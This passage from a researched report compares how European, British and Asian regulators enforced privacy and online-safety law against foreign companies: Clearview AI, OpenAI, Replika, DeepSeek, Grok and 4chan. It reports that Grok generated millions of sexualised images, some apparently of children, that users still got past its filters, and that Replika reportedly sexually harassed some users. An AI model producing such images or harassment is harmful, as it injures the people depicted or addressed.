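| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

By October 2025, European regulators had fined Clearview AI about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Clearview had not paid, noyb said in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The company argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no presence or customers in the EU. The Dutch regulator replied that the database contains Europeans' data, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Facial Recognition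 Firm Clearview AI Hit with Criminal Complaint in Austria* reports. That is a good argument that EU law can apply to Clearview, but it doesn't help regulators collect the fines.

Clearview did fight the British fine. In 2023 a first tribunal cancelled it because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and governments, whose activities it considered outside British data law. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company does not acquire a foreign state's exemption by selling to that state, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain. According to the law firm EM Law (2025), automated collection of public images can count as monitoring if the purpose is to identify or profile people, and an overseas company can be covered because its tool lets others monitor people.

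The judges did not restore the fine but sent the case back to the first tribunal, which must now accept that the British regulator had jurisdiction, according to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and has apparently not ruled yet. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company told the court it does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview loses, the regulator will still have to collect £7.5 million from a company with nothing in Britain.

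noyb tried another route in Austria on 28 October 2025, when it asked prosecutors to act against Clearview and its managers. Some headlines spoke of criminal charges, but noyb filed a complaint, and prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone. Section 63 of Austria's data-protection act makes certain breaches a crime. A conviction could matter more than a fine because noyb says executives could face jail and personal liability, particularly if they travelled to Europe. That threat would not work against executives who stay at home.

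In 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview without a legal basis. The police were a simpler target because, like the hospital in the triage example, they could not claim to be outside Swedish law.

Clearview has also changed its practices more in response to courts in its home country than to European regulators. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois biometric data law and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

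### Italy, Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against chatbots earlier than most regulators. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was concerned that Replika could harm children and emotionally fragile people, and that the app had no real age check. Luka blocked the app in Italy. In 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million for processing personal data without a valid legal basis, among other breaches, and found that its age checks were still deficient. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model.

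Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued its order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, but it blocked Italian users itself and began talks with the Garante. It reopened the service on 28 April. By then it had published fuller privacy information, added an age check for Italian users and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data for training.

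The Garante had done well so far, but its later fine failed in court. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a public information campaign. The main grounds, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

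The court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but it did not clear the company's training methods. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had made an Irish company responsible for its European users in February 2024, while the Italian inquiry was still open. That change took the case away from the regulator that had started it, although a local office usually makes enforcement easier.

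The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". That count omits Luka's fine, but including it would barely strengthen the record.

### DeepSeek and three regulators

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released a chatbot app in January 2025 that became popular worldwide within days. The company also published the weights of the model behind the app. Three regulators then pursued much the same complaint, that the app sent users' data to China without proper protection, with different results.

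The two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though people who had installed it could often still use it. DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that the chatbot can invent facts. The authority closed that case around the start of 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

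In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local agent and admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads at the regulator's suggestion. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent user data abroad without consent, including users' prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, rewrote its privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April.

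Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to protect German users' data properly, stop sending it to China, or withdraw the app. The company did none of these. In June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must review such reports and decide whether to act, but they are not obliged to remove the reported content.

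Comparing these three cases is more useful than comparing different companies, because the app, developer and published weights were the same each time. Whether DeepSeek was willing to comply probably depended on what each regulator wanted. Korea asked for a better policy, proper consent and an end to one flow of data, all changes the company could make in weeks. Kamp's request concerned a basic part of the service, since DeepSeek stored its users' data in China and could not change Chinese law. To comply, it might have had to keep German data in Europe and prevent staff in China from opening it.

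### Grok's sexualised images

The dispute over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, concerned the images it produced rather than how it handled data. In late December 2025 the social network X, which Musk also controls, let users tell Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

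Southeast Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia did so the next day and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by the start of February, after the company promised safeguards. X had limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, before any of the blocks, and it announced technical restrictions on 14 January, so the blocks cannot have been the only cause of its changes.

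Britain and the EU opened investigations that are still running. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert, it concluded on 3 February that xAI was outside the investigation, leaving only the company that runs X. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, after X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. It has made no findings on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible consequences, including a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, court orders requiring advertisers and payment firms to withdraw or internet providers to block the site.

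The European Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January, and it was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service and none mentioned Grok. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not enforced the ones it has. That criticism is fair for Grok on X, but the DSA requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess such risks, so small undressing apps are exempt from that duty. An amendment to the AI Act now bans undressing apps, with fines of up to €35 million. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban took effect in December and that the Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users.

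#### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, got a binding order sooner than either regulator did. It sued xAI and X's American and Irish companies in Amsterdam in February 2026, and the court ruled on 26 March.

The defendants were all foreign, so the judge first had to establish jurisdiction. xAI had named itself in its European privacy policy as responsible for Dutch residents' data, and the GDPR lets people sue such a company where they live. Images of invented children may contain nobody's personal data, so the judge needed another basis for those. The harm in the Netherlands gave the court jurisdiction over X's Irish company in Dublin, and a Dutch rule on connected claims then extended that jurisdiction to the two American companies, including xAI in California.

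xAI said that it had made such images impossible and also that it could not guarantee full compliance. The judge in Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) found these statements hard to reconcile. The judge also saw no reason why the safeguards covered Grok's website and Grok on X but apparently not its separate app. Offlimits showed that on 9 March it had still been able to turn a photo of a real person into a sexualised video. That was the day the two sides met to discuss the safeguards.

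The court banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing or spreading child abuse images there. X may not offer Grok while xAI breaks either ban. The penalty is €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*:

€10,000,000 ÷ €100,000 = 100 days

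The penalty would stop growing after 100 days of breach, so a rich company could treat it as a cost. But the order also binds the Irish company, and an Irish court could help collect the penalty from that company.

Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban in effect applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives. The court did not rule that the ban applies worldwide, although it is hard to see how xAI could apply it only to photos of Dutch residents.

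### 4chan goes to court in Washington

4chan is an American message board rather than an AI company, but its dispute with Ofcom matters for AI developers because it shows what happens when a foreign company refuses to comply and argues its case in its own country's courts.

In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of illegal content. According to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and Kiwifarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025), 4chan did not reply, and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, blocked British visitors but later let them back in. The two forums sued Ofcom in Washington that August, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. 4chan responded with a cartoon of a hamster when Ofcom fined it £520,000 in March 2026 over age checks, risk assessment and terms of service.

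On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, has immunity in American courts. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands were lawful. He observed that, since the forums said they had nothing abroad, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the forums could claim the protection of the courts.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members of Parliament in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might eventually have to accept that it would not collect its fines (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan and so is not neutral, treats the remark as proof that Ofcom cannot win in the United States. The remark is not a ruling, but it is consistent with the American practice of not enforcing foreign fines.

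Dawes also said that companies had paid two of the eleven fines imposed under Britain's Online Safety Act since March 2025. Four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors, and three had changed nothing. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes these figures from the political blog Guido Fawkes. The four blocks protect only British users who do not hide their location, and hiding it is easy.

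Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further than the judge's remark. Byrne says either would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over such orders. If one became law, a regulator that fined a Californian AI developer for its model's output might be sued in California.

Large companies with business in Britain behave differently. Meta, TikTok and X also objected when Ofcom demanded data on how many users had seen harmful content, but they challenged the demand in the High Court in London and lost in October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026).

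### Who complied?

The table compares the cases by what the authorities had to work with.

| Case | Local office or assets | Local revenue | Intermediaries within reach | Weights downloadable | Complied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview, EU and UK | None | None, it says | Almost none, except police who use it | No | No |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | None at the time | Subscriptions | Payment firms, internet providers | No | Yes, within a month |
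| Replika, Italy | None | Subscriptions | App stores, payment firms | No | Partly |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | A local agent | Little, as the app is free | App stores | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Italy and Germany | None | Little | App stores, internet providers | Yes | Not with the privacy regulators |
| Grok, EU and UK | X's Irish company | Advertising and subscriptions | App stores, payment firms, advertisers, internet providers | Not the image tool | Partly |
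| 4chan, UK | None | Little | Internet providers, payment firms, advertisers | Not applicable | No |

A local office helps, but judging by the table, it does not seem essential. OpenAI had no EU office in 2023, and DeepSeek had only an agent in Korea, yet both co-operated. X has an Irish company but has not brought Grok into full compliance.

Whether a company wanted the country's users explains its response better than local revenue does, since DeepSeek gave its app away. OpenAI and DeepSeek were both trying to grow quickly and had something to lose from being blocked. Clearview did not need the European public as customers, and 4chan preferred a legal fight to age checks. The difficulty of complying also mattered. A new privacy notice is easy to add, but deleting Europeans' faces might have ruined Clearview, which probably cannot tell where most of the people in its photos live.

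Intermediaries are most useful to regulators when the service is an app. Apple and Google have offices and revenue in almost every country, so a regulator that cannot reach a developer can usually reach them. They cannot do much about a service that people open in a web browser. Blocking a whole website is also subject to the free-expression limits that the European Court of Human Rights set in cases against Turkey and Russia.

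These six companies are not a fair sample. Each became famous because something went wrong, and two of the firms that resisted are known for defying authority. A company that quietly changes its product after a regulator's first letter does not make the news, so the cases probably make regulators look weaker than they are. Several outcomes could also change, since the Clearview appeal and both Grok investigations are still open. The cases do support the claim that a company can ignore foreign fines for years if it has no local office or customers and doesn't want any. They don't show which of the conditions in the table matters most, because the companies with local revenue usually also had intermediaries and wanted to stay.

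### Did the model itself change?

Most of the sanctions changed access to a model or the service around it. In 2023 OpenAI changed its notices, settings and age check, but it did not have to retrain the model that Italians went back to using. The objection form could only affect later training. The 2024 fine did concern how OpenAI had trained its model, but the court annulled it before it was clear what compliance would have involved.

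Grok is the closest to an exception. X's first restrictions, in January, partly depended on whether a user's country banned such images. By March the companies' lawyers said that safeguards on pictures of real people applied "globally", which would also have protected people in countries that had taken no action. But these safeguards were filters and other limits on what users could request, and they did not always work. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters got Grok to sexualise pictures of people even after telling it that the people pictured had not consented. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

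Luka also removed erotic conversation from Replika worldwide in February 2023, within days of the Italian order. It later restored the feature for existing users. The timing suggests a connection, but the Garante had not asked for the removal, and journalists had recently reported that the chatbot was sexually harassing some users.

Orders against DeepSeek's app could not restrict access to the model's published weights. People in Italy could still download them after the January 2025 order, and companies elsewhere ran the model on their own servers. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. None of this required DeepSeek's permission, and DeepSeek's own version did not change.

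Regulators have forced AI developers in their own countries to change their models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a Californian photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Because Everalbum was based in the US, it could not argue that it was outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

A filter like Grok's would do little to fix the triage assistant, because the fault is in how the model ranks patients, not in a type of request the developer could refuse. Someone would have to retrain the model, and none of the foreign regulators in these cases has yet made a company do that.
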